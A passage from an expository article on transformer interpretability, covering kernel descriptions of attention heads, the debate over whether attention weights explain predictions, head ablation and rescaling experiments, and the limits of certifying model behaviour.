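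The rule was also hard to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A kernel that compares only the two words could not have predicted this, but a kernel on the features could have if someone had first worked out what the earlier head did.

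### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Researchers debated a similar question before most of these methods existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions with a recurrent layer, averaged the results using attention weights and predicted a label. Papers often presented the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

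The attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of importance, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. The rank correlation between the weights and the gradient-based measure was about 0.4 on a collection of film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of sorting messages about hockey and baseball. Simpler networks that process every word separately before averaging gave correlations of about 0.7 on the same film reviews. In one negative review the network attended mostly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of 0.006.

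The kernel view suggests one way that changing attention weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. A weighted average depends on its weights only to the extent that its values differ. If the recurrent layer has spread the information behind a classification across the text, so that each position alone would give a probability between 0.00 and 0.02, no choice of weights can produce a probability outside that range. In label averaging the values are labels, which do differ, so the weights matter more. This is another form of the embedding objection.

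Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

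They also pointed out that some tasks did not need attention. Weighting all words equally lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. For this reason, they excluded the two news datasets. For the others, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and must average the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores.

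| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The attention network's weights helped a different network on all four datasets, so they contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained the adversarial network in the last row to make the same predictions with weights as different as possible. Except on the anaemia records, its weights were much less useful to the other network. Even so, the adversarial networks predicted as well as the originals on all four datasets with clearly different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter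 concluded that nobody should treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for inference between sentences, so the result may depend on the task.

The dispute produced a useful distinction between whether an explanation is plausible, meaning it makes sense to people, and whether it is faithful. A list of similar examples is nearly always plausible. The output test cannot show that such a list is faithful, but the context and intervention tests can at least show that it is not.

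### Removing and rescaling heads

Later work moved from changing attention weights to changing whole heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this literature. In the basic experiment, ablation, researchers set a head's output to zero or to its average over a dataset and measure how much worse the model becomes. According to the review, researchers could remove most of the heads in BERT with little loss, and the heads with the clearest attention patterns were not always the important ones. Removing induction heads, by contrast, selectively damaged learning from examples in the prompt. The review also credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with evidence from head ablation, but their experiments changed attention weights rather than heads.

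Researchers can also scale a head's output up or down. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which suppressing 32 heads reduced toxic text by 34 to 51 per cent, considerably more than suppressing randomly chosen heads did. Such results show that particular heads influence particular kinds of output.

Ablation can overstate or understate a head's importance. Deleting a head may put the model in an internal state it never reached in training, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Deleting a head with several functions also removes all of them at once. Redundancy can hide a head's importance. If two heads each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and that answer wins by 3, removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Backup heads, which become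 active only after another head fails, create the same problem.

Removing a head can show that it matters but not whether it averages labels, copies a word or suppresses an answer, so it is a limited test of a kernel description. Kamath and colleagues' edits to keys are more informative because they change the comparison but not the values. A direct test of label averaging in a language model would edit the key of one solved example so that its weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1, then check whether the answer moves by the amount the weights and labels imply. Freezing the other heads would stop them from compensating.

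### Which uses a kernel description can support

A kernel description that passes the context test even approximately is useful for finding influential examples. To find out which of 1,000 labelled examples produced an answer, someone could remove each one in turn and run the model 1,000 times. With the kernel weights, they can first remove the ten examples with the highest weights, and then a few with low weights to check that the ranking holds. The weights need not be exact, because rerunning the model tests each candidate. The same ranking can guide a search for mislabelled examples, or suggest which ones to replace when an answer looks wrong.

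A kernel description can also generate hypotheses about a head. For example, Luger and colleagues found same-set behaviour in a head, and a statement about similarity between queries and keys led to predictions that they could check on new sentences. The description remained useful even though it covered only part of what the head does.

Certifying behaviour is much more demanding, because a certificate has to hold for every input in a stated range. Exact label averaging with a fixed kernel would provide one. If no example has a weight above 0.05 and the predicted probability is 0.70, the prediction cannot fall below 0.50 unless at least five labels change. But a trained model only approximates the kernel, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it, and testing cannot provide one. If a description makes no mistake on 1,000 random prompts, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it fails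 on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of prompts of that kind. Rare failures could remain, and someone could seek them out deliberately. The test also gives no assurance about other kinds of prompt, as the head that stops responding after 1986 illustrates.

Building the kernel in helps only where the constraint applies. KernelICL's predictions always lie between the smallest and largest labels. The bound on changed labels does not apply to KernelICL, because its weights depend on the labels.
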